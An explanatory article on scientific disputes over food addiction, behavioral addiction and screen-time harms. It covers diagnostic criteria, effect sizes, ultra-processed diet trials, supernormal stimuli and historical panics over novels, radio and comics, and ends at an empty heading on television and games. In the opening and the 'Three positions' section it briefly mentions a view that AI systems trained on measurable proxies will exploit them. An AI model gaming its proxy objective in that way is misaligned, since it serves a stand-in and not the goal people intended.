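# Scientific disputes over food addiction, behavioral addiction and screen-time harms

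## What counts as addiction, and how the size of a harm is measured

Food addiction and behavioral addiction are contested ideas in psychiatry and psychology. A behavioral addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a drug. Food addiction is the proposed equivalent for eating, especially eating ultra-processed food, which is industrial food made largely from extracted or modified ingredients and additives. Psychiatrists broadly accept that gambling can be addictive, but they disagree about video games, pornography, social media and food. A related dispute concerns how much screens harm people who are not addicted. A popular explanation for all of these habits is that human drives evolved in a world without such products, and the products overpower them. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the same habits as proof that a system trained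 on a measurable stand-in for a goal goes badly wrong once it finds a way to exploit the stand-in.

Most participants in these disputes would accept a loose definition of addiction as continued use or behavior with impaired control, craving and harm, but they disagree about the exact criteria. They also disagree about the size of the harms, since "harmful" in a headline can mean a doubled risk or a difference too small for a teacher to notice.

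### The diagnostic criteria

Two manuals set the official terms. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, in 2013. The World Health Organization finalized ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in 2019. DSM-5 has no diagnosis called "addiction". The APA's term is substance use disorder, and people often keep the older word for its severe end, according to *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders*. The diagnosis rests on eleven criteria, given here in plain words after the list in *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders*:

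1. taking more of the substance, or taking it for longer, than one meant to
2. trying to cut down or stop, and failing
3. spending a great deal of time getting the substance, using it or recovering from it
4. craving it
5. failing in one's duties at work, school or home because of it
6. carrying on despite the trouble it causes with other people
7. giving up or cutting back important social, work or leisure activities
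8. using it repeatedly in situations where that is dangerous
9. carrying on despite a physical or psychological problem that it may have caused or worsened
10. tolerance
11. withdrawal

Two or three of these symptoms within a year count as a mild disorder, four or five as a moderate one, and six or more as a severe one. Any two are enough, so there are 2,036 possible combinations, and two people with mild disorders may have no symptom in common.

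Impaired control, which the first two items describe most directly, is a gap between what a person intends and what the person does. Someone who plans to drink two glasses but regularly finishes the bottle has impaired control. Finishing the bottle as planned does not show impaired control, though it may be a sign of other problems. In *What is a mental disorder?*, Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021) apply the idea to pornography and find it unclear whether a person who watches compulsively, but can limit it to private viewing at home, has a disorder. They would be more inclined to diagnose a person who feels compelled to watch at work and risks losing the job, though both people could watch for the same number of hours.

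Tolerance means that the same amount has less effect than it used to, so the person needs more. Withdrawal is the set of symptoms that appear when use stops or falls, such as shaking and sweating after long, heavy drinking. Another dose relieves them. Craving is a strong desire or urge to use. The APA added craving to its criteria in 2013, when it merged the older diagnoses of "abuse" and "dependence" and dropped the criterion of legal problems, as *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5* describes.

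Withdrawal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a DSM-5 diagnosis of substance use disorder, though lay readers tend to take it as the mark of true addiction. DSM-5 describes no withdrawal syndrome for inhalants, yet a person can have an inhalant use disorder. Caffeine has a recognized withdrawal syndrome but no official use disorder. A patient who takes opioids for pain exactly as prescribed may become physically dependent without qualifying for the diagnosis. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* describes successive editions of the manual as increasingly emphasizing this distinction between physiological dependence and disorder. So whether people have withdrawal symptoms after giving up crisps or Instagram would not settle whether either is addictive.

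The substance criteria need some adaptation for behavior, because an activity has no measurable dose of a drug. For gambling, tolerance becomes a need to bet larger sums for the same excitement, and withdrawal becomes restlessness or irritability when cutting down. Other gambling criteria, such as "chasing" losses and relying on others for money, have no close equivalent for drugs. A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires four criteria within a year. For gaming, the provisional DSM-5 criteria require five of nine symptoms, which include tolerance and withdrawal. ICD-11 omits those two and requires impaired control over gaming, priority for gaming over other interests, and continued or increasing play despite harm, together with significant impairment. Researchers who study food have mostly used the substance criteria directly, through a questionnaire called the Yale Food Addiction Scale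 (YFAS).

How many people count as addicted depends heavily on these choices. In Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?*, the psychologist Mark Griffiths requires all six of his own criteria: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. By that standard, he says, very few people are addicted to shopping or gaming. *The Lancet Psychiatry Urges Rules for Infinite Scroll, Autoplay and Addictive Design* (Jang, 2026) reports that an international commission of the journal estimated in November 2026 that 10% or more of the world's population may experience "problematic usage of the internet". That category ranges from minor difficulties in everyday life to serious clinical disorders, and includes gambling, shopping and anxious searching for health information. The estimate is compatible with Griffiths's claim because it doesn't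 count only people who are addicted.

### How a condition enters a manual

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) used to revise its diagnostic manual as a whole, at long intervals. It now accepts proposals from anyone on a rolling basis. *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR* describes the procedure (DSM-5-TR is a revised text of the fifth edition). Most proposals must include data on validity, reliability and clinical usefulness, and describe possible bad consequences. A steering committee posts the well-supported ones for public comment and sends its recommendations to the APA's Board of Trustees for approval.

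A "condition for further study" is not an official diagnosis, and clinicians are not supposed to treat it as one. The APA prints provisional criteria for it in a separate part of its diagnostic manual so that different research groups can investigate the same thing. Internet gaming disorder and caffeine use disorder have had this status since 2013. A condition with this status may later become an official diagnosis, but that is not guaranteed.

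The committees look, roughly, for harm and dysfunction. Harm means distress or impairment. Dysfunction means that some psychological or biological process has gone wrong, which is much harder to establish. Stein and colleagues mention Jerome Wakefield's influential definition of mental disorders as "harmful dysfunctions". He understood dysfunction in evolutionary terms, which is awkward for the popular story about evolved drives. If a taste for sugar is working as it evolved to, and it is the food supply that has changed, the eater may be harmed even though nothing in them has malfunctioned.

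Stein and colleagues reviewed contested cases from the preparation of DSM-5 and found no rule that would decide future ones. They note that the causes of many mental conditions are poorly understood, and that psychiatrists infer dysfunction from crude markers such as symptom severity. They also warn that "biological difference does not point to dysfunction", a caution that applies to arguments based on brain scans. Gambling entered the DSM in 1980 as an impulse-control disorder, alongside kleptomania. The APA reclassified it as a behavioral addiction in 2013, partly because brain imaging had shown reward activity similar to that produced by drugs.

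The official position in late 2026 is as follows.

| Behavior | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Gambling disorder, a behavioral addiction | Gambling disorder, a behavioral addiction |
| Gaming | Internet gaming disorder, a condition for further study | Gaming disorder, a full diagnosis |
| Compulsive sexual behavior, including pornography use | No diagnosis; the APA rejected a proposal | Compulsive sexual behavior disorder, an impulse control disorder |
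| Social media use | No diagnosis | No diagnosis |
| Food | No diagnosis of food addiction | No diagnosis of food addiction |

The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announces no new addiction diagnosis, so the DSM-5 column is unchanged. It proposes a new structure, more attention to biological markers and a change of name to Diagnostic and *Scientific* Manual. The next version will be a "living document" online, without a strict timeline, according to the public radio station WBHM (2026). Griffiths expects it to add gaming disorder but no other new behavioral addiction. News.at's *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen digitale Suchtfallen* reports that the *Lancet Psychiatry* commission acknowledged in November that problematic social media use is absent from the official classifications, but insisted that it does considerable harm.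 The researcher Alexandra DiFeliceantonio told Scientific American that there is a proposal to include food addiction in the DSM.

The standard of evidence has varied from case to case, so the table is not a list of which conditions are real. *Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction*, which advocates a food diagnosis, fairly points out that caffeine use disorder was listed for further study on the basis of nine cross-sectional studies of small clinical samples, while ultra-processed food has not been given even that status. But this may equally be a reason to think the caffeine decision was generous.

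### Effect sizes

A diagnosis sorts people into cases and non-cases. Most research on screens and social media instead estimates how strongly measures of use and well-being are associated across a whole population, and reports the result as an effect size.

The correlation, r, describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no such relationship. It can also be read in terms of standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the correlation between screen time and distress is 0.10, for example, people who are one standard deviation above average in screen time will on average be a tenth of a standard deviation above average in distress. On a distress scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, their predicted score is 51.

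The square of r is the variance explained, meaning the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. When r = 0.10, that share is 0.01, or 1%. The remaining 99% reflects everything else that affects distress and error in the questionnaire.

The standardized difference, d, compares two groups:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

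To convert r into d, suppose that half of a sample are users and half are not. In a variable that takes only two values, equally often, the values lie two standard deviations apart. The groups' average distress therefore differs by 2r standard deviations of the whole sample. Dividing by the slightly smaller spread within each group gives

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.10, d is 0.20 / 0.995, or about 0.20. On the distress scale above, users would average about two points more than non-users. By the usual rule of thumb, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, an r of 0.10 or a d of 0.20 is "small", and an r of 0.30 (9% of variance, a d of about 0.63) is "medium".

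The same finding can be expressed in several ways, and writers can choose the one that suits them. "One percent of the variance" sounds like nothing. Yet with d = 0.20 and bell-shaped scores, if 5% of non-users are above the threshold for serious distress, then about 7.4% of users are, which sounds like a public health problem. But a randomly chosen user will be more distressed than a randomly chosen non-user only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups. None of these figures is misleading by itself, but they don't show whether the average conceals large harms to a few people and no harm to many others.

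Effect size also differs from statistical significance, which concerns only whether chance could easily have produced a result. In a survey of 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant but explains a hundredth of one percent of the variance.

Another way to measure harm is to multiply the number of people affected by the cost of each case. The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission calculated that problematic internet use could cost the United Kingdom £10–12 billion a year, around 0.4% of gross domestic product, if 5% of the population were affected. The estimate depends on that assumed prevalence, and News.at reports that the authors concede the figure is uncertain.

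### What different study designs can show

The same r = 0.10 can support quite different conclusions, depending on how the researchers obtained it.

A cross-sectional study measures everything once. The study of compulsive shopping that prompted the Live Science article compared three types of shopper among 241 German adults and found more anxiety, depression and impulsiveness in the compulsive buyers. This result fits at least three explanations: shopping makes people anxious, anxious people shop for relief, or a third factor such as debt or an unhappy marriage causes both. Much of the evidence considered by the *Lancet Psychiatry* commission has the same problem. The commission describes links with poor schooling and obesity, but the direction of cause is mostly unclear.

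A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show which of two things came first. With repeated measurements, it can also compare people with themselves, for example by testing whether teenagers who game more than usual one year are more depressed than usual the next. This removes fixed differences between people, such as genes or family background, but not things that change during the study. A divorce or a new school might increase gaming first and depression later, which would make it look as if gaming had caused the depression.

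In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use a product or go without it, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Experiments provide the strongest support for causal claims, but those claims are usually narrow. A trial in which adult volunteers leave a social network for a month estimates the effect of a month's absence on adult volunteers, who know which group they are in and may have guessed what the researchers hope to find. It provides little evidence about the effects of ten years of use beginning at age eleven, which researchers will not test in a trial. For long exposures, they sometimes use natural experiments, such as the arrival of a service in some towns before others. These come closer to random assignment, provided that the outcomes were not already changing differently across the towns.

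### Three positions

According to the exploitation view, companies turn food, games and feeds into supernormal stimuli, and many people lose control as a result. Supernormal stimuli are artificial triggers that draw a stronger response than the natural ones the response evolved for.

Skeptics argue that new products regularly provoke more alarm than the evidence warrants, that the products' average effects are small, and that calling people addicted treats their enthusiasm or other troubles as a disease.

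The proxy-failure view holds that when a measurable stand-in for a goal is rewarded (sweetness for nutrition, clicks for satisfaction), it stops tracking the goal. On this view, these habits are examples of that general pattern, and AI systems will repeat it.

Exploitation theorists and skeptics disagree about whether overeating and heavy gaming, pornography or social media use meet a reasonable standard for addiction, and about what dopamine, appetite drugs and unaided recovery show about the people affected. They interpret the same small correlations differently because they disagree about whether a minority is badly harmed even though the average effect is small. Each camp also questions the funding of the other's research, and they dispute whether the evolutionary explanation makes falsifiable predictions. The proxy-failure view depends on some of these answers. It also depends on whether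 the human record shows that pursuing a stand-in for a goal too hard typically ruins the goal, or only that the two sometimes diverge.

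## The case that commercial products exploit evolved drives

According to the exploitation view, sugar, fat and salt were scarce for most of human history, and people who liked them were more likely to survive and have children. The taste for sweetness was a fairly reliable guide to a good diet because sweetness usually came in ripe fruit, along with fiber and vitamins. Food companies can now sell sweetness without the fruit. They can also test many versions of a snack and keep the one that sells best, regardless of its effect on people's diets. This problem is called evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that was useful in one environment becomes harmful in another.

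Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, makes the broadest version of the argument in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She points out that other animals seldom meet supernormal stimuli outside an experiment. "We make our own," she writes, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs." A laboratory animal that escapes will return to natural stimuli, according to a *Harvard Gazette* article on her book (2010), but people live among their inventions and cannot easily get away from them.

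The teddy bear shows how a market could produce such a stimulus without anyone intending it. The earliest teddies, Barrett writes, looked like bears, with a low forehead and a long snout. Over the following century the forehead grew and the snout shrank, until the toy had the proportions of a baby. Toymakers only had to notice which bears sold and make more of them, which required no theory of parental instinct. A snack manufacturer or an app developer can do the same.

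Ashley Gearhardt, the University of Michigan psychologist who led the development of the YFAS, puts more weight on deliberate design. She compares ultra-processed foods with cigarettes. Tobacco companies process a leaf into a product that delivers nicotine quickly, and she argues that food companies do much the same with refined carbohydrates and fats, combining them in proportions that rarely occur in nature. Whether the result is addictive is a separate dispute. Bryce Martinez, a Pennsylvania teenager, has made a similar accusation in court. According to Ong (2026), in *What Big Food really doesn't want you to know about ultra-processed snacks*, he developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16 and later sued Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and eight other companies. A legal complaint is not evidence of what the companies intended. Ong puts ultra-processed food's share of the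 US diet at 55%, and at 67% among teenagers.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extends the argument to phones in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that children evolved to learn through free play and face-to-face contact, and that a "phone-based childhood" replaced a "play-based childhood" in the early 2010s. He says social media companies appeal to adolescents' need for status and acceptance, and offer them likes and followers in place of friends. His version of mismatch is partly about deprivation, since a child who loses sleep and play to a phone might suffer even if nothing on the screen were supernormal. Researchers disagree about how much harm phones do.

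### Gull chicks and dummy eggs

The idea of a supernormal stimulus comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on animal behavior. He and his students built dummies and varied their features to find out which features triggered an instinctive response. Barrett describes songbirds that left their own pale blue eggs, dappled with gray, to sit on bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots, which were so large that the birds kept sliding off. Batchelder (2011), in *Deidre Barrett—Supernormal Stimuli*, notes another example from Barrett's book, in which geese preferred a volleyball with enhanced markings to their own eggs. Having no upper limit on their preference for bigger or more boldly marked eggs did geese no harm in natural nests, where no egg is the size of a volleyball.

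Tinbergen's most famous subjects were newly hatched herring gull chicks. A parent feeds its chicks only after they peck at the red patch on its yellow bill, as Bob Sundstrom recounts for the bird conservation group Audubon. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colors and counted the pecks. In related tests, a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head.

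The textbook version of the color experiment is tidier than the original. The biologist Carel ten Cate reread the first reports and found that Tinbergen had changed his account over the years. In an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013), ten Cate relates the changes partly to "expectancy biases", the tendency to find what one expects. In the original data, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen suspected that his procedure was flawed because the chicks had seen the red patch more often than the others and might have lost interest in it. He adjusted the totals to allow for this, but later gave the adjusted ranking without mentioning the adjustment. In a *Nature* report that Talpa quotes in *The red spot*, the journalist John Whitfield likened the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary" with each retelling. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate,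 Bruins and colleagues, 2009) also reports a repeat and extension of the experiment.

This does not refute the idea of supernormal stimuli, because the evidence for them comes from the banded rod and the oversized eggs, not the ranking of patch colors. Generalizing from gulls to people is a bigger problem. Tinbergen's chicks had barely hatched, and he could change the color of a patch while leaving the rest of the head alone. Adults have decades of experience with food, and a packet of cookies differs from an apple in sweetness, texture, price, advertising and much else. Among commercial products, researchers have come closest to separating such influences experimentally with food.

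### Hall's inpatient trial

Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led the first randomized trial of how an ultra-processed diet affects calorie intake and weight, reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). The researchers admitted ten men and ten women to a hospital ward for 28 days. Their average age was 31 and their average body mass index was 27, which is slightly overweight. Each participant spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's results on both diets.

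The participants had up to an hour for each meal and could snack all day. The researchers told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted, and the kitchen provided twice the calories they needed. The researchers designed the meals on the two diets to match in calories, sugar, fat, carbohydrate, sodium and fiber. About 84% of the calories in the ultra-processed meals came from ultra-processed food, compared with none in the unprocessed meals. Participants wore loose clothing and could not see their daily weight, but they knew that the study was partly about how much they would eat on each diet, which might have influenced them.

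On the ultra-processed diet, participants ate 508 more calories a day, with a standard error of 106. They gained an average of 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Nearly all the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. Protein intake hardly changed, which fits the "protein leverage" hypothesis that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. The ultra-processed diet contained slightly less protein, but Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calories. The difference was still 459 calories a day in the second week of each diet.

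The participants found the two diets about equally pleasant. Their ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1, which chance could easily produce. This counts against the view that people overeat ultra-processed food because it is so delicious. But the trial was small, and the data are compatible with a true difference of ten points. The participants also gave their ratings after the first bite, which may not capture what makes a person keep eating.

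Hall and colleagues suggested that energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food, might explain part of the excess. The ultra-processed meals were low in fiber, so the researchers dissolved fiber supplements in drinks, and the weight of the drinks lowered the average energy density to that of the unprocessed meals. But without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed food. People also ate it 17 calories a minute faster, perhaps because it was softer and easier to swallow.

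One little-noticed result suggests that the particular menu matters. Each participant spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, and ate a set of meals not served on other days. On chamber days, people ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one).

### Taste, energy density or eating speed

Hall's next trial at the NIH tests energy density separately from "hyper-palatability", which is defined by ingredients rather than enjoyment. CSPI, a US consumer group, explains that hyper-palatable foods are high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. Participants eat each of four diets for a week. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) gives the composition of the meals, and Hall described the intake of the first half of the participants in an interview with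 Bonnie Liebman of CSPI's magazine.

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Intake compared with the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 88% | 1.95 | 74% | About 1,000 calories a day more |
| Ultra-processed, high in energy density only | 80% | 1.90 | 56% | More, though perhaps by a smaller amount |
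| Ultra-processed, low in both | 81% | 1.01 | 55% | No overeating |

People did not overeat on the last diet, although it was 81% ultra-processed and contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. Processing alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause overeating. Results from the other two ultra-processed diets suggest that energy density is a cause, and that hyper-palatable food may add to its effect. Once again the participants' pleasantness ratings did not differ significantly, and this time neither did their eating speed. These are interim results from 18 of a planned 36 people, and Hall presented them before peer review.

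Dutch researchers have nevertheless made a good case that eating speed affects how much people eat. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* says the similar pleasantness ratings in Hall's first trial failed to confirm the hyper-palatability explanation, and proposes that texture plays a role instead. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this on 41 young adults with two ultra-processed diets, one of foods with textures that people eat slowly and the other of foods that they eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the diet of firmer, slower foods, according to Infobae's *Por qué algunos alimentos ultraprocesados pueden ser más perjudiciales que otros* (2026). The proposed mechanism is that signals of fullness take about 20 minutes to reach the brain, and a fast eater gets through more food in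 that time. An 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026), also found that people ate less of slower foods and did not make up for it later.

The effects look smaller outside a hospital ward. In a trial reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London gave 55 adults food for two eight-week periods. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating, and people lost weight on both, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. SciTechDaily's *Eat More, Weigh Less* (2025) gives the estimated deficits as 290 and 120 calories a day. That 170-calorie gap is about a third of the gap in Hall's first trial. The minimally processed diet was also lower in energy density, so the result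 does not isolate the effect of processing. A US study of older adults, described in Popular Science's *Eating less ultraprocessed food supports healthier aging, new research shows*, does not isolate it either. The 36 people who completed it ate less and lost weight on two diets low in ultra-processed food, but the researchers compared these diets only with the participants' usual ones.

Researchers at Virginia Tech matched the diets' energy density in *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) to test whether an ultra-processed diet changes later appetite. They gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 just enough calories to keep their weight steady for two weeks on each diet, then offered them a buffet. Overall, participants did not eat more after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did, according to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods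 May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*, but a difference between age groups in such a small sample needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Processing may have other effects even when diets are matched. In *Even when calories and nutrients match*, Dolan (2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients, though a larger rise after one meal does not by itself show that people will overeat.

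Hall's first trial also contains evidence against simple versions of the energy density and speed explanations. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, including Hall, 2025) reanalyzed the trial's data and found that people on the unprocessed diet ate 57% more solid food by weight at meals. The weights would have been equal if people had eaten a constant weight of food, as they tend to do when researchers secretly alter energy density, and the unprocessed meals would have been lighter if eating slowly had simply made meals smaller. People on the unprocessed diet ate large portions of fruit and vegetables and left pasta, steak and cream.

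Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people seek vitamins and minerals as well as calories. On the unprocessed diet, they had to eat low-calorie plants to get enough of them. On the ultra-processed diet, vitamins and calories came together in foods such as pancakes and French toast sticks. The team also measured how evenly each meal divided its energy between carbohydrate and fat:

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|

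Here x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat. An even split (x = 0.5) scores 1, and a meal with x = 0.9 scores 0.2. People ate more calories when the blend was more even, and ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82, against 0.74 for unprocessed ones. The blend index and a measure of fruit and vegetable intake together accounted for 289 of the 330 extra calories a day that people ate as solid food at ultra-processed meals. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers devised the analysis after the trial and because a meal that gets much of its energy from vegetables will nearly always be low in calories.

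Of the three explanations, energy density has the most support and taste the least, at least if taste means conscious enjoyment. The Dutch trials show that eating speed can matter when the food in both conditions is ultra-processed. This is still a kind of mismatch, because people take in a lot of calories before they feel full, but it is not much like a goose choosing a volleyball. The evidence is also limited, since the trials that *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) reviews lasted eight weeks at most and had about 10 to 55 participants.

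### The just-so objection

Critics of evolutionary psychology often call its explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and other animals their features. The classic version of the objection is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. They complained that their colleagues would divide an organism into traits, invent a use for each one, and accept the story because it was plausible. If a story failed, they said, their colleagues would invent another instead of doubting that the trait was an adaptation. The spandrels in the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. They are an unavoidable by-product of putting a dome on arches, although the mosaics in the cathedral of San Marco fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect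 had designed the building around the mosaics.

There are two plausible evolutionary explanations for why people like mixtures of fat and carbohydrate, and we can't tell which is correct from the appeal of these foods. Brunstrom and colleagues mention a proposal that humans adapted to choose such mixtures because they provide more energy for the same fullness. They also cite evidence that fat and carbohydrate act on separate reward pathways whose effects reinforce each other. If so, the strong appeal of a croissant could be a by-product of two older preferences, without any history of selection for the combination.

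Barrett's book is particularly open to the objection because she uses a single concept to explain "most areas of modern human woe". Her discussion of teddy bears shows how easily someone can fit an explanation to a known result. Researchers found that four-year-olds picked a bear with adult features almost two and a half times as often as a babyish one, while children aged six to eight picked the babyish bear three times as often as the adult-looking one. Barrett says this "makes perfect sense", since a small child gains nothing by becoming attached to babies. Yet if the four-year-olds had preferred the babyish bear, someone could have called it early practice at parenting. The older children may also have learned from other toys what a teddy is supposed to look like.

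Defenders reply that a mismatch hypothesis, unlike a mere story, can be shown to be wrong. It requires that the trait was useful in the old environment, that the environment has changed in a relevant way, and that restoring the old conditions will reduce the harm, and researchers can look for evidence on each point. If people had eaten just as much on Hall's unprocessed diet, that would have counted against a mismatch explanation of overeating. This is a fair answer to the charge that such hypotheses are untestable, but it is less effective against the charge that the tests do not support the evolutionary part. A successful prediction favors the evolutionary account only if rival accounts predict something else, and someone with no view about evolution could also have predicted that people would eat fewer calories when their food was mostly vegetables, fruit and plain meat.

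Overeating of ultra-processed food is a case where the predictions do differ, at least in principle.

| Test | If the food is a superstimulus | If learning, price and availability explain the overeating |
|---|---|---|
| People try the food for the first time | They overeat at once, whatever they grew up eating | They overeat only after experience with it, and upbringing matters |
| Researchers strengthen a taste beyond its natural range but keep calories and texture the same | People eat more | People eat more only if they have learned to associate the taste with calories or another reward |
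| Both kinds of food are free and equally easy to get | The overeating continues | The part due to price and availability disappears |
| The food becomes expensive or hard to find | Many people go to some trouble to keep eating it | Most people switch to something else |

Hall's first trial comes closest to the third test. Both diets were free and readily available, yet people ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed one, so price and availability cannot explain the difference. They may still explain much of what people eat at home. Ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of the ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, against $151 for the unprocessed ones. Hall told Liebman that the United States produces 15,000 calories of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, some of which goes into ultra-processed food as cheap ingredients. He blames the obesity epidemic on this glut, which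 farm policy partly caused.

The trial cannot separate an innate response from a learned one. The participants were about equally familiar with both diets, and most of their blood measurements barely changed on the ultra-processed diet, which suggests that they ate much the same way at home. Newborn babies like sweet tastes, so some of the attraction is clearly innate, but that does not show that a tendency to lose control over doughnuts is innate too. Barrett also allows for learning: "People get pleasure from what they have gotten used to getting pleasure from." The second test would be the most informative, especially with people who had eaten little ultra-processed food before. The interim NIH results tentatively suggest that hyper-palatable combinations make people eat more at the same energy density, but those diets contained different foods, and the participants were adults who had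 already eaten foods like pizza and ice cream.

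## The case that alarms over new products are usually exaggerated

Skeptics answer the exploitation view with a historical argument. For about 250 years, adults have warned that some new entertainment was corrupting the young or taking over their lives, and the predicted harm has seldom appeared. They conclude that a new alarm is probably mistaken too, and that people should ask for good evidence before believing it. They usually make this argument about social media, though *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* extends it to some current concerns about AI.

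Social media may be harmful, but on this argument adults' alarm is only weak evidence of it, because they would probably have been alarmed either way. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* gives a reason to think so by reporting that people with personal experience of a new technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. The level of alarm would then depend partly on what the adults happened to grow up with. The paper adds that this should not by itself calm fears about any particular technology, since a dangerous one could still come along.

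### Novels and radio

In late eighteenth-century England, critics said that novels gave young women false ideas about love, made readers callous, and damaged their eyesight and posture. Vogrinčič (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th Century in England*, quotes a magazine writer who claimed to have seen mothers weeping over a heroine while their children cried for bread. The essayist Vicesimus Knox called novels "sweetened poison" in 1778 and thought young people deprived of them would learn to enjoy "plain and wholesome food", by which he meant history books. Another writer wanted a tax on novels. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* reports that some people diagnosed "reading addiction".

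Nothing came of the proposals to tax or prohibit novels, and people went on reading them. Vogrinčič concludes that the fear was out of proportion because nobody ever proved the harm and no disaster followed as novels spread. She acknowledges that she has no figures. Her evidence is enough to rule out a catastrophe, but a modest effect on some readers could easily have gone unnoticed.

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. The alarm over radio produced at least some data. Mary Preston (1941), in *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime*, studied 200 children aged 6 to 16, using a questionnaire about their emotions and a history from each child's parent. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) recounts that she judged more than half to be severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. Preston compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's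 drinking. The children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

Preston's study was cross-sectional, so the link may have arisen because nervous or neglected children spent more time with the radio. Another study from the period shows why a comparison group matters. Children in juvenile court often said that gangster programs had influenced them, but *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) describes a finding that delinquent and non-delinquent boys from similar neighborhoods liked much the same programs.

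Later researchers largely ignored Preston rather than refuting her. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, found that the experts newspapers and magazines consulted mostly thought radio thrillers were harmless or even beneficial. These experts relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas such as catharsis, the release of pent-up emotion. Research supporting their view was "sparse", and psychologists took little interest in the question until television arrived. The reassurance about radio therefore had little more evidence behind it than the alarm did.

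### Wertham's case against comics

The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime comics damaged children and contributed to juvenile delinquency. He applied the term "crime comics" to nearly every comic book on sale, including *Superman*. His book helped inspire televised Senate hearings that year, and the comics industry responded with its own censorship code.

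Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with the book and found that he had changed children's ages, rearranged their words and left out other likely causes of their behavior. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* gives several examples. Wertham split the remarks of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five boys, and left out the boy's comment that he had learned about robbery from the movies. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, but did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had a reading disability.

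In a later lecture, *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*, Tilley (2019) described a boy who, according to Wertham, had fired an air gun at a policeman. According to the clinical notes, a different boy fired it. But Tilley also told Boing Boing (2013) that some of the evidence in Wertham's book was unadulterated.

Even accurate notes could not have supported Wertham's conclusion. Market surveys cited by Tilley found that more than 90% of American children and more than 80% of teenagers read comics, so nearly all delinquents would have been comics readers whether or not comics had any effect. Wertham needed to show that delinquents read more comics than similar children who stayed out of trouble, and to rule out other explanations for the difference.

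Tilley's discovery discredits Wertham's evidence, but it does not show that the comics of 1954 were harmless. Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a major problem after the restrictions, which counts against comics as its main cause, though a small contribution is harder to rule out. The experience of later generations is not much help either, because the code had removed much of the material that worried Wertham from the comics they read.

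### Television and video games

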